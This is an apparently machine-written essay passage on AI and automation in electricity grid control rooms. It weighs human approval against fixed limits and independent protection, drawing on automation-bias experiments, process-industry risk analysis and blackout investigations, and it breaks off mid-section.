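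These precedents show that automatic action can be normal and useful on a grid, but not that it is safe with any software. Each of the four systems has a narrow task, and engineers can work out in advance what it should do for given inputs. A program that has learned its behaviour from data may be much harder to predict. Automation also carries out bad settings promptly, as the wind turbines in South Australia did in 2016. Manual control has weaknesses too, and operators in Spain were still switching some voltage-control equipment by hand before the 2025 blackout.

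### Software in place of human review

Some supporters go further and argue that software can replace most human review of changes to settings and programs. A validation program applies the same test to every setting, while human reviewers can get tired or skip a step because a construction project is late. If an engineer entered a droop setting of 50% instead of 5%, a simple rule on permitted values would reject it.

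The best argument is that software can simulate far more cases than a person could consider. A hypothetical grid with 10,000 lines, transformers and generators has 10,000 possible single failures and 49,995,000 possible pairs of failures. At one millisecond per case, a computer would need 10 seconds for the single failures and about 14 hours for the pairs. An engineer who spent a minute on each case would need almost seven days, working nonstop, for the single failures alone.

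This is a strong argument for simulating every change, but a weaker one for removing the engineer, because a simulation covers only the cases somebody thought to include and depends on the model somebody supplied. A simulation of the South Australian wind farms would have exposed the harmful setting only if it had included both the limit on repeated voltage dips and a storm that caused more dips than the limit allowed. Automated checks have also let harmful changes through.

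In market dispatch, ERCOT found that wrong input data caused most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market. Its validation team looks for them with a model based on fixed rules, but the process is slow and prone to error, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a replacement that combines statistical tests with machine learning, and early results indicate that it finds the causes faster. These are pricing errors, and many may have done no physical harm. Still, as in this case, the alternative to human review is often an old set of rules rather than a full simulation.

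### From advice to action by late 2026

Published accounts up to late 2026 mostly describe transmission operators using AI in their control rooms to forecast or advise. In August 2025, ERCOT had two machine-learning tools, which forecast the energy stored in batteries and the consumption of large flexible customers. It considered language models that would recommend emergency measures, such as cutting off load, only as a future possibility. It also acknowledged that few of its staff were prepared to develop and use machine-learning software, which is a problem for any plan that relies on staff to recognise when such software has gone wrong. TenneT's GridOptions only advises. The French zonal controllers do act on their own, but their published design uses model predictive control, with an explicit model and limits, rather than a system trained on past decisions.

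Even a tool that only recommends actions has to fit operators' schedules. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) notes that European grid operators have to settle changes to the grid's layout before the main stages of redispatch planning, which leaves an optimisation program very little time to finish.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) presents a controller that changes both the grid's layout and generators' output in a simulated benchmark, without an operator approving each step. As a precaution, it keeps a substation layout that the researchers validated beforehand for two lines whose loss would be especially dangerous. When it restores curtailed renewable output, it also keeps the increase at least 30 MW below the amount by which other generators could reduce theirs. Success in a benchmark would not show how the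 controller copes with faulty meters or a switch that sticks.

Companies that sell control systems also present control as a precondition for AI. In an interview in *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), Mark Robens of Siemens Energy says that AI in power plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected operational data. This is a vendor's claim about its own market, not evidence that plants have handed decisions to AI.

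Regulators already warn that the increasing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Operators can grow more dependent on software even when it only gives advice. If they stop preparing their own plans and accept whatever it recommends, a system designed for level 4 will work much like one at level 7.

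## The case for relying on fixed limits and independent protection

Supporters of fixed limits assume that people will sometimes approve a bad action or miss an alarm. They want the grid to stay safe when that happens, so they would restrict in advance what any controller, update or operator can do. They can accept human review as an extra safeguard, but would give it little or no credit when calculating how safe a system is.

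This approach relies on hard limits, independent protection and safe defaults. A hard limit is a bound that a device enforces whatever command it receives. Independent protection measures the equipment with its own sensors and disconnects it or shuts it down when a reading goes outside its safe range. A safe default is the state equipment falls back to when it loses contact with its controller.

Suppose a program controls a 50 MW battery. The inverters reject any command to change output by more than 10 MW a minute. A separate relay disconnects the battery if the voltage leaves a safe range, and if the program stops sending commands, the inverters gradually reduce output to zero. A faulty update to the program could make the battery charge at the wrong time, but couldn't switch it from full charging to full discharging in a second. The limit has to be stored in a part of the device that the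 program has no permission to change, because otherwise the update could change the limit too.

### Doubts about human oversight

Much of the argument against relying on reviewers comes from outside engineering. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful", which none of them defines.

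Green argues that all three approaches assume abilities that people mostly lack. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign them. Officials with real discretion often use it badly, accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones. Police in London, for instance, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

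Second, Green argues that these policies do harm by lending legitimacy to flawed systems. Green thinks an agency that trusts an algorithm only if people frequently override it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. A utility would make the same mistake if it installed a poorly tested switching program and reassured its regulator that an operator always had the final say.

The strongest objection to Green's argument is that its examples come mostly from courts, policing and welfare, where officials predict what a person will do and may never learn whether they were right. A grid operator can compare a recommendation with meter readings, often sees the result of an action within minutes, and may have information the software lacks. Even in Green's own field the record is mixed. An evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of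 the tool's errors.

Green proposes that agencies show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. He would not simply remove the human, and he calls it an open empirical question how far better design could improve oversight. He is writing about judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a decision, which is different from an engineer's review of relay settings weeks before anyone applies them. His argument gives utilities a good reason to demand evidence before they credit a review step, but it does not establish that the step deserves no credit.

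The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, took up the same problem in September 2025. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve assumptions that it considers flawed:

| Subject | Flawed assumptions |
|---|---|
| The technology | The system will work only in the conditions its designers expected. It will hand unusual cases to a person. |
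| People and technology together | Automation does not influence human judgement. A decision is not automated if a person supervises it. Operators have the authority to decide. Combining people and machines works better. Operators have adequate means to override the system. Transparency and explanations improve oversight. Oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings. |
| People's behaviour | Operators know what to do. They are able to do it. Their intentions suit the role. |

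Several of these correspond to factors in the product r × d × b. A system that fails to recognise an unusual case will not hand it to a reviewer, which lowers r. A reviewer without authority cannot block the harm, which lowers b. In Poland, advisers at the public employment service could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so. Reviewers' intentions also matter. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, many employees approved debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

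The list shows how oversight can fail, but not how often. Some of the assumptions are also sounder in a control room than in a welfare office. For example, North American standards give certified system operators explicit authority to act. EDPS defends oversight as one of several complementary safeguards and adopts four conditions for effective oversight: operators need a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. A utility could use these conditions to find gaps in its own review steps.

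### Who takes the blame

Requiring a person's approval also affects who is blamed after an accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to absorb a crash. The operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, and an indirect one misled the operators into thinking there was too much water. They shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that others had designed the control room,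 skimped on maintenance and failed to enforce standards.

A grid operator could be in a similar position after spending 30 seconds approving a plan based on data that the control room could not check. But unfair blame does not show that operators fail to prevent accidents. Utilities and investigators could address the unfair blame directly by establishing who is responsible for the software, settings and staffing. Elish also acknowledges that the pattern is not universal. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

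Her cases are more informative about protection itself. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had automatic emergency braking, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. If it had been on, it would probably have stopped the car in time. Uber had removed an independent layer of protection and left a safety driver as the last one. At Three Mile Island the automatic pumps started, but people turned them off. Both cases support making protection hard to disable.

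If a system hands control to a person by default, its safety depends on whether that person is ready to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot could no longer work, and control passed to the pilots. They stalled the aircraft and never recovered, and it hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

### How much credit an operator can earn

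The process industries, such as chemicals and fuel storage, have a way of putting numbers on this dispute. Britain applied it widely after an accident in December 2005 at the Buncefield fuel depot. A petrol tank there overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour exploded, according to Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*. The method is called layers of protection analysis, or LOPA:

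1. Analysts estimate how many times a year something will start the sequence that leads to the accident, such as the failure of a tank gauge.
2. They identify the layers of protection that could each stop the sequence without help from the others, and estimate the chance that each will fail when needed.
3. They multiply these numbers together. They may also include the chance of other necessary conditions, such as calm weather or a source of ignition.
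4. They compare the result with a target. If the result is too high, the gap determines how reliable an additional automatic safety system must be.

Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An alarm then calls on an operator, who fails to respond correctly one time in ten. If the operator fails, an independent trip should shut the equipment down, but it fails one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of an accident is:

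0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or 1 in 10,000

Without credit for the operator, the calculated risk is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. If the target is 1 in 10,000, a company that gives no credit needs a trip that fails only once in 1,000 demands. Giving credit can therefore save a lot of money, so companies have a motive to be generous with it.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that analysts typically assume a failure rate of 0.1 for an operator in a well-designed system. A rate of 0.01 may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and with continuing review. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm and the operator's response as a low-integrity safeguard if they reduce risk by up to a factor of ten. If a company claims a greater reduction, the whole arrangement,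 including the operator, must meet the standard for automatic safety systems.

Even a factor of ten is subject to conditions. The Process Safety Leadership Group (PSLG), a joint body of regulators and the fuel industry, set out many of them in its 2009 *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*.

- **Enough time.** The operator must be able to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and bring the transfer of fuel safely to a halt before the tank overflows.
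- **A clear procedure.** For alarms that count as safety-related, HSE cites industry guidance that each should have a simple, written response that never varies, and that operators should train in it.
- **Independent equipment.** If the accident begins with a failed tank gauge, an alarm from the same gauge earns no credit. Nor can the operator rely on a valve whose failure started the problem.
- **Available attention.** Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, says HSE would refuse credit where the operator has other demands on their time.

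Treating protections as independent when they are not can greatly understate the risk. In the example above, suppose half of the controller's failures come from a bad sensor that also feeds the alarm, so the operator gets no alarm and cannot help. The expected frequency becomes (0.05 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.00055 a year, or about 1 in 1,800. An analyst who overlooked the shared sensor would report 1 in 10,000.

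Chambers and Pearson describe mistakes of this kind that regulators found in the analyses fuel companies submitted after Buncefield. Some companies claimed that operators would fail only once in 1,000 times, which HSE's specialists considered very low without strong evidence. In the example, using that figure would turn 1 in 10,000 into 1 in a million without any change to the equipment. One engineer did not know where his company's error rates had come from, only that it had always used them. None of the studies listed a human-factors specialist among the participants.

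*LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) reports that some companies give operators no credit, partly because human error at a particular site is so hard to measure. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) argues for crediting them because an operator can recognise a false alarm and prevent an unnecessary shutdown, which a simple trip cannot do. This matters on a grid, where an unnecessary disconnection may itself do harm.

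A failure rate of 0.1 means that r × d × b is 0.9, so each factor must be about 0.97 if all three are equal. This is demanding, but plausible for a trained person with one distinctive alarm and one prescribed response. Approving a new switching plan is different because there is no fixed response, time may be short, and the operator often judges the plan using the same grid model and measurements that the software used to produce it. By the standards of the process industries, a utility could not claim that such approval reduces risk by a factor of ten without specific evidence. Occasional, informal checks would get no credit, since PSLG says that analysts should not credit them even for a task as simple as noticing that a tank is overflowing.

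### How grid practice differs

Grid engineers usually apply the simpler N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any one element, however unlikely that loss is. Unlike layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the rule doesn't require an estimate of how often an accident will happen.

Suppose two lines, each rated at 100 MW, supply a city. Together they can carry 200 MW, but if one failed, the other would have to carry everything. Operators therefore limit the total to 100 MW, unless a fast automatic scheme can remove the excess. Because this margin is already in place when a line fails, nobody has to react in the first few seconds. Protection against a second failure depends heavily on operators, who have to rearrange the grid after the first so that it could survive another.

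N-1 protects less well against bad software or settings, because it is designed around the loss of a single piece of equipment. One setting can disable many pieces at once, as the limit on voltage dips did at South Australia's wind farms in 2016. A faulty remote update to thousands of inverters would be the same kind of common-cause error, in which one flaw defeats several safeguards together. Planners study some multiple failures, but only combinations they have thought of.

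Safe defaults are also harder to choose on a grid than at a fuel depot, where stopping the flow into a tank is almost always safe. HSE gives the removal of power as an example of a simple protective action, but on a grid the loss of power is often the harm that protection should prevent. Disconnecting a wind farm may protect its turbines while pushing the rest of the system closer to collapse. Holding the farm at its last setpoint is less disruptive, but becomes dangerous if demand changes while the farm is out of contact.

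### Limits are settings too

The main objection to this view is that fixed limits still depend on human judgement, because someone has to choose each limit, enter it correctly and change it when the grid changes. HSE counts parameter settings as part of a safety system's software, so a new trip threshold needs the same care as new code. The limit on repeated voltage dips in South Australia was itself a protective setting. Protection can also spread a failure, as it did when some generators tripped prematurely during the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

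Buncefield shows that installing an independent protective device does not guarantee protection. The tank had a separate device meant to prevent overfilling. According to an analysis published by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the company responsible for installing and maintaining the device did not understand that its design was unsuitable for this purpose.

Protection that rarely acts can also fail without anyone noticing. Chambers gives a simple formula for the average chance that a device will fail when needed:

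chance of failure = rate of hidden dangerous failures × time between tests ÷ 2

If a trip develops such a fault 0.02 times a year and technicians test it annually, the chance that it will fail when needed is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, the value in the earlier example. If they test it only every five years, the chance rises to 0.05, and the frequency of accidents rises from 1 in 10,000 years to 1 in 2,000 years. Although the trip operates without human action in an emergency, its reliability depends on regular testing by people.

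Supporters can reply that this work is easier to do well than live approval. A trip has a few settings, which rarely change, and engineers can test them without time pressure. Missing limits also cause trouble. In 2022, a change flooded routers at the Canadian telecom company Rogers with data, and the routers had no overload limit. Engineers can also protect the final safeguard from remote mistakes. After Buncefield, investigators recommended that a depot receiving fuel be able to stop the flow without relying on a distant operator or a communications link. The equivalent for an inverter would be a limit that it enforces locally and that nobody can change through the ordinary update channel.

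This reply is persuasive for limits that mark a clear physical danger, such as a voltage that would destroy equipment, but less persuasive where the right limit depends on the state of the grid. For example, the battery that may change its output by only 10 MW a minute could have added little more than 1 MW in the seven seconds it took South Australia's wind farms to cut back in 2016. Engineers could lift the limit whenever the frequency falls sharply, but then a faulty frequency reading could also lift it, and someone would have to choose the threshold.

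## Do operators notice when a recommendation is wrong?

People who want a human to approve each consequential action expect a trained operator to catch most bad recommendations, because operators understand the grid and often know things the software doesn't. Supporters of supervision by exception would agree, provided the operator has few enough cases to review each one properly. Those who prefer fixed limits expect operators to miss many errors under either arrangement. These groups disagree about d, the chance that a reviewer who receives a harmful change recognises it as harmful.

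Nobody appears to have published a measurement of d for grid operators using a decision-support tool. The closest evidence comes from flight simulators, picture searches, medicine and process plants. Most of it suggests that people miss a large share of the automation's errors when it is usually right.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic reasons for doubting that operators will notice errors. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be the hardest. The operator then gets less practice at them. Knowledge that people rarely use becomes harder to recall, so a skilled operator who spends years watching a machine may no longer be skilled. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the experience of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next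 generation would lack it.

People are also bad at monitoring automation. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened. An alarm can monitor the automation instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes try to keep operators alert by making them log readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

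Even an operator whose attention never flagged couldn't check a computer's decisions in detail, because companies install computers to weigh more factors than a person can, and more quickly. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" when the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough. A grid operator can see that a plan to cut off a hospital is strange, but not that a wrong line rating has made the computer rank the seventh-best of 10,000 switching plans first.

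Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a power station slowly loses output, automatic generation control raises output at other stations and the frequency stays near 60 hertz, so operators get no warning from the most familiar reading in the control room.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and parts of it fit a modern grid poorly. Few operators at a busy transmission desk spend half an hour watching nothing happen. The point about lost practice has held up better. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4%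 afterwards. Patients were not assigned at random, so something else may explain part of the fall, but Bainbridge predicted this kind of decline.

### Experiments on missed errors

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people watch automation that is usually reliable. Forty people flew a simple simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing the routine's failures.

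When the participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and the reliability pattern made no difference. This is somewhat at odds with Bainbridge's claim about vigilance, although a 30-minute session hardly tests it. The result suggests that operators miss failures mainly because other tasks compete for their attention. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one. This supports the case for supervision by exception, as long as the software actually relieves the operator of other work.

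Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on wrong advice in 1999, and *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students used a flight simulator in which they tracked a moving target, reported when they passed points on a map and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always correct.

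Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six that needed a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these (65%), and almost a quarter of the students followed all six. For wrong instructions, d was therefore about 0.35, even though the evidence needed to reject them was on the same screen.

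These students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average they thought it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, but it did so 94% of the time. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching made more errors of both kinds. So an operator who believes the software makes mistakes may still follow its wrong recommendations.

Students with the aid still did better on average, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it. That average favors keeping the aid, but the worst possible error might be a reason to drop it. Worst-case errors matter a lot on a grid, because one bad switching decision can do far more harm than many good ones prevent.

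Rare errors are harder to spot, even when no computer gives advice. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner. Reviewers of a recommendation system that was wrong 1% of the time would be in a similar position, and improving the system would make its remaining errors even rarer.

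*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to see how such effects change as automation takes on more of a job. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. A program that recommends opening a particular breaker selects an action, so it carries more of this risk than a state estimator, which only calculates the load on a line.

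### From students to trained operators

Some differences between a grid operator and a student in a simulator raise d, and others lower it. Operators have years of experience and face serious consequences if they are wrong. They often have minutes to decide, while the gauges in Skitka's experiment returned to normal after ten seconds. But the students could check an instruction by glancing at an instrument they knew to be correct. An operator checking a switching plan may have to consult several displays, some of which may draw on the same faulty data as the plan.

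Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like those in the 2014 analysis can predict performance in a complex workplace, because such workplaces behave in ways that simple ones do not. A transmission control room is that kind of workplace. Their objection makes it unwise to apply a figure such as 65% to operators, but it gives no reason to assume that operators do well.

Tests on professionals suggest that expertise only partly protects against following wrong recommendations. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire,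 and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. A fire warning is unusually frightening, so the study may overstate how readily professionals accept ordinary advice.

In a more recent test with current AI, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with recommendations from a language model available (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for those who received the unaltered recommendations. If the flawed cases account for the whole difference, the errors lowered the average score on those cases by about 23 points. The physicians could consult other sources, and all had completed 20 hours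 of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

This study is closer to a day-ahead decision in a control room than the flight simulators are, because it involves qualified people, a written recommendation and time to think. But the physicians worked from paper cases and had no patient to examine. A grid operator can often check a recommendation against live measurements, which should help when the software's estimate of the grid's current state is wrong. Measurements would help less with a forecast, because there is nothing to measure yet.

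### What is known about grid operators

The most direct grid study is a pilot with one experienced participant, reported in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022). The researchers ran it in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. Their tool, ACAT, used a neural network to recommend what to do when contingency analysis showed that losing a line or transformer would push the grid past its limits. The participant dealt with seven scenarios on a simulated grid, with and without the tool.

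He showed the opposite of automation bias. He avoided ACAT in many of the seven scenarios where it was available, and in five of them he rated it below his written procedures on every measure of trust. ACAT too often recommended cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort, and he resolved every scenario without doing so. It also identified locations by number instead of by the substation names that operators use. He said that interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem himself.

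The researchers did not classify each recommendation as right or wrong, so the pilot gives no value for d and is at most suggestive evidence that an expert recognises poor advice. It also shows that a reviewer can miss a better solution by rejecting advice. In at least two scenarios, the participant fixed the problem with less disruption to the grid when he had the tool, though he had already faced one of them without it. His trust did not improve. ACAT was an early prototype with conspicuous faults. A mature grid tool would be more like the aid given to students in Skitka's experiment, which was right 94% of the time.

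People can also undermine a good check by not carrying out the plan they tested. In one of the pilot's scenarios, the participant tested a plan in the simulator's study mode, and it cleared every violation. He then carried out a shorter version on the main console, confident that it would be enough, but some violations remained.

Other grid evidence concerns operators' attitudes. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators for *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*. The operators considered automation essential for a grid that is becoming more volatile, but worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025) appears to report the same questionnaire in more detail. Nine of the 15 were optimistic about more automated tools, and nine were dissatisfied with the tools they had. Some complained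 that software arrived with bugs and little training.

One respondent told Svensson, "We double-check everything," and wanted to replace much of this checking with automation and "trust the processes". That is understandable in someone who spends hours comparing numbers that usually match, but a review step can gradually disappear because checking feels least useful when errors are rare. Another operator wondered whether staff would stay practiced in manual procedures or forget how to work without automation. Fifteen volunteers can't represent the industry, and their opinions don't measure how many errors they catch. TenneT's test of GridOptions with eight operators didn't measure this either, because it included no bad recommendations.

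### Alarms that compete for attention

An operator can recognise a bad recommendation only by noticing something that contradicts it, which in a control room is often an alarm. If alarms arrive faster than the operator can read them, the operator can easily miss the contradiction. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse operators rather than help them.

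The process industries have benchmarks for this. EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British-based industry body, rates the average number of alarms that one operator receives in normal operation:

| Average rate per operator | Rating |
|---|---|
| Less than one in 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |
| One in 5 minutes | Manageable |
| One in 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
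| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |

After a major upset, the guide considers up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes manageable and more than 100 definitely excessive.

An explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 did much to establish such limits. An electrical storm had disturbed the plant that morning, and liquid built up behind a valve that was shut although the control system showed it as open. For about five hours the operators tried to stabilise the plant without finding the cause. The liquid eventually overwhelmed the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. HSE's investigation found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds.

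The operators at Milford Haven had enough information to work out that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. But the displays gave them no clear overview of the process, and the alarms kept them busy with symptoms of the problem. An extra approval step would have done little to help them, but fewer and better-ranked alarms might have helped.

Grid operators also face a flood of events in a major disturbance. One of Svensson's respondents complained that the SCADA system gives many events the same priority, which makes it hard to know what to react to. Operators are tempted to accept a recommendation at such a moment because it gives them a way to proceed, and they have very little attention left to question it.

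### Three minutes for each recommendation

The practical effect of d depends on how many recommendations an operator has to review. A system that makes 240 recommendations in a 12-hour shift leaves the operator at most three minutes for each. If 1 in 100 is wrong, the operator sees an average of 2.4 wrong ones per shift. Wolfe's volunteers found 70% of tools that appeared in 1% of pictures, and an operator who catches wrong recommendations at that rate would approve an average of 0.72 per shift. A desk staffed around the clock has 730 shifts a year, so it would approve about 526 wrong recommendations annually. The table gives results under different assumptions.

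| Recommendations that are wrong | Share the operator catches | Wrong ones approved per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 35% | 1.56 |
| 1 in 100 | 70% | 0.72 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70% | 0.07 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 35% | 0.16 |

Making the tool ten times as reliable helps more than raising the operator's catch rate from 70% to 90%, even if the operator becomes much less vigilant as errors grow rarer (last row). This is a good argument for spending money on the software first, but not for removing the operator. The table counts all wrong recommendations equally, and although most would be harmless or reversible, a few might not be.

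If the operator also mistakenly rejects 5% of the 237.6 correct recommendations, each shift would have about 12 unnecessary rejections and 1.7 justified ones. About seven out of eight objections would then be wrong. An operator with that record may become reluctant to object, and colleagues may stop taking the objections seriously.

Three minutes is also a short time to examine a plan properly. When the PNNL participant first worked through each of the seven scenarios without the tool, he took about five to ten minutes, and eight on average. Solving 240 problems at that pace would take 32 hours. In three minutes, an operator can judge whether a plan looks reasonable, but can't normally solve the problem independently and compare the results.

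One recommendation every three minutes falls between "manageable" and "likely to be over-demanding" on the EEMUA scale for alarms, and a recommendation usually takes more thought than an alarm. The experiments on advice do not justify applying the process industries' usual failure rate of one in ten to a stream of varied recommendations.

### Training, explanations and options

Supporters of human approval can attribute these problems to design and preparation. Skitka tested several simple remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Telling students that they must verify every instruction, adding the word "Verify" to each message, and having a second person help to monitor all made no significant difference. The last result is a concern for control rooms that rely on a colleague to catch mistakes, although the second student also had arithmetic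 problems to solve.

Training that explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them did help. Students who received it followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, and d rose from 0.36 to 0.57. The training had no effect on how they responded to events that the aid failed to announce. The 2010 review, however, concluded that training does not prevent automation bias. The physicians' 20 hours of AI training did not protect them either, but the study had no untrained group to show whether they would have done worse without it.

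Letting people experience an aid's failures seems more promising than describing those failures to them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained people to run a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid, and exposed some of them to failures of the aid during training. Those participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate the risk of accepting a wrong one. Utilities already use simulators and could add faulty recommendations to their exercises. But as Bainbridge cautioned, no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general ways of checking rather than a list of known errors.

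Many people advocate explaining recommendations to operators, but there is limited evidence that this helps them notice errors. Slides from NASA's engineering academy propose transparency as a way to keep the benefits of highly automated systems while reducing the problems people have when those systems fail. However, an explanation usually draws on the same data as the recommendation. If someone has entered too high a rating for a line, the explanation will follow logically from that rating and show plenty of spare capacity. Displaying the rating next to the line's usual loading gives the operator a chance to notice the mistake. An explanation that only describes the reasoning may make a wrong plan more convincing, a danger Green also found in government algorithms.

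Bainbridge suggested that if people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if that is not the most efficient way to reach a decision. Utilities may therefore have to accept a plan that is less than optimal if they want operators to be able to check it meaningfully.

Showing several options, as GridOptions does, should help most when one option has a flaw that the others lack, because comparing options can't reveal an error they all share. No one has yet published a test of whether grid operators reject more bad plans when they see several options instead of one.

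In a more demanding variant, operators form their own plan before they see the software's, so they have something independent to compare with the recommendation. At the PNNL participant's average of eight minutes per problem, an operator could do this for about 15 of the 240 recommendations in two hours of a shift, so the utility would need a reliable way to choose which 15.

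## Do operators have the information and the time to step in?

An operator can stop a harmful development only with accurate information about the grid and enough time to act on it. In Ohio in 2003, operators had more than an hour but did not know that their own lines were failing. In Spain in 2025, there were warning signs all morning, but the final collapse took less than 90 seconds.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

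The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It began in the territory of FirstEnergy, a utility that supplied Cleveland and Akron. MISO, a regional body, was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, responsible for watching the wider grid and warning of trouble. Both organisations lost essential software that afternoon, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

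MISO's state estimator normally ran every five minutes and provided the input for the contingency analysis. At about 12:15 its result had too large an error because its model showed a line in service that was out. An analyst turned off the automatic trigger while looking for the cause, corrected the model, ran both programs successfully by hand and went to lunch without turning the trigger back on. Nobody noticed until about 14:40. By then another line had tripped, and the estimator failed again because the model did not receive that line's status automatically. An engineer identified the right line at 15:09, but a MISO operator mistakenly said it was in service, which delayed the work by another 20 minutes. The programs were fully back in automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

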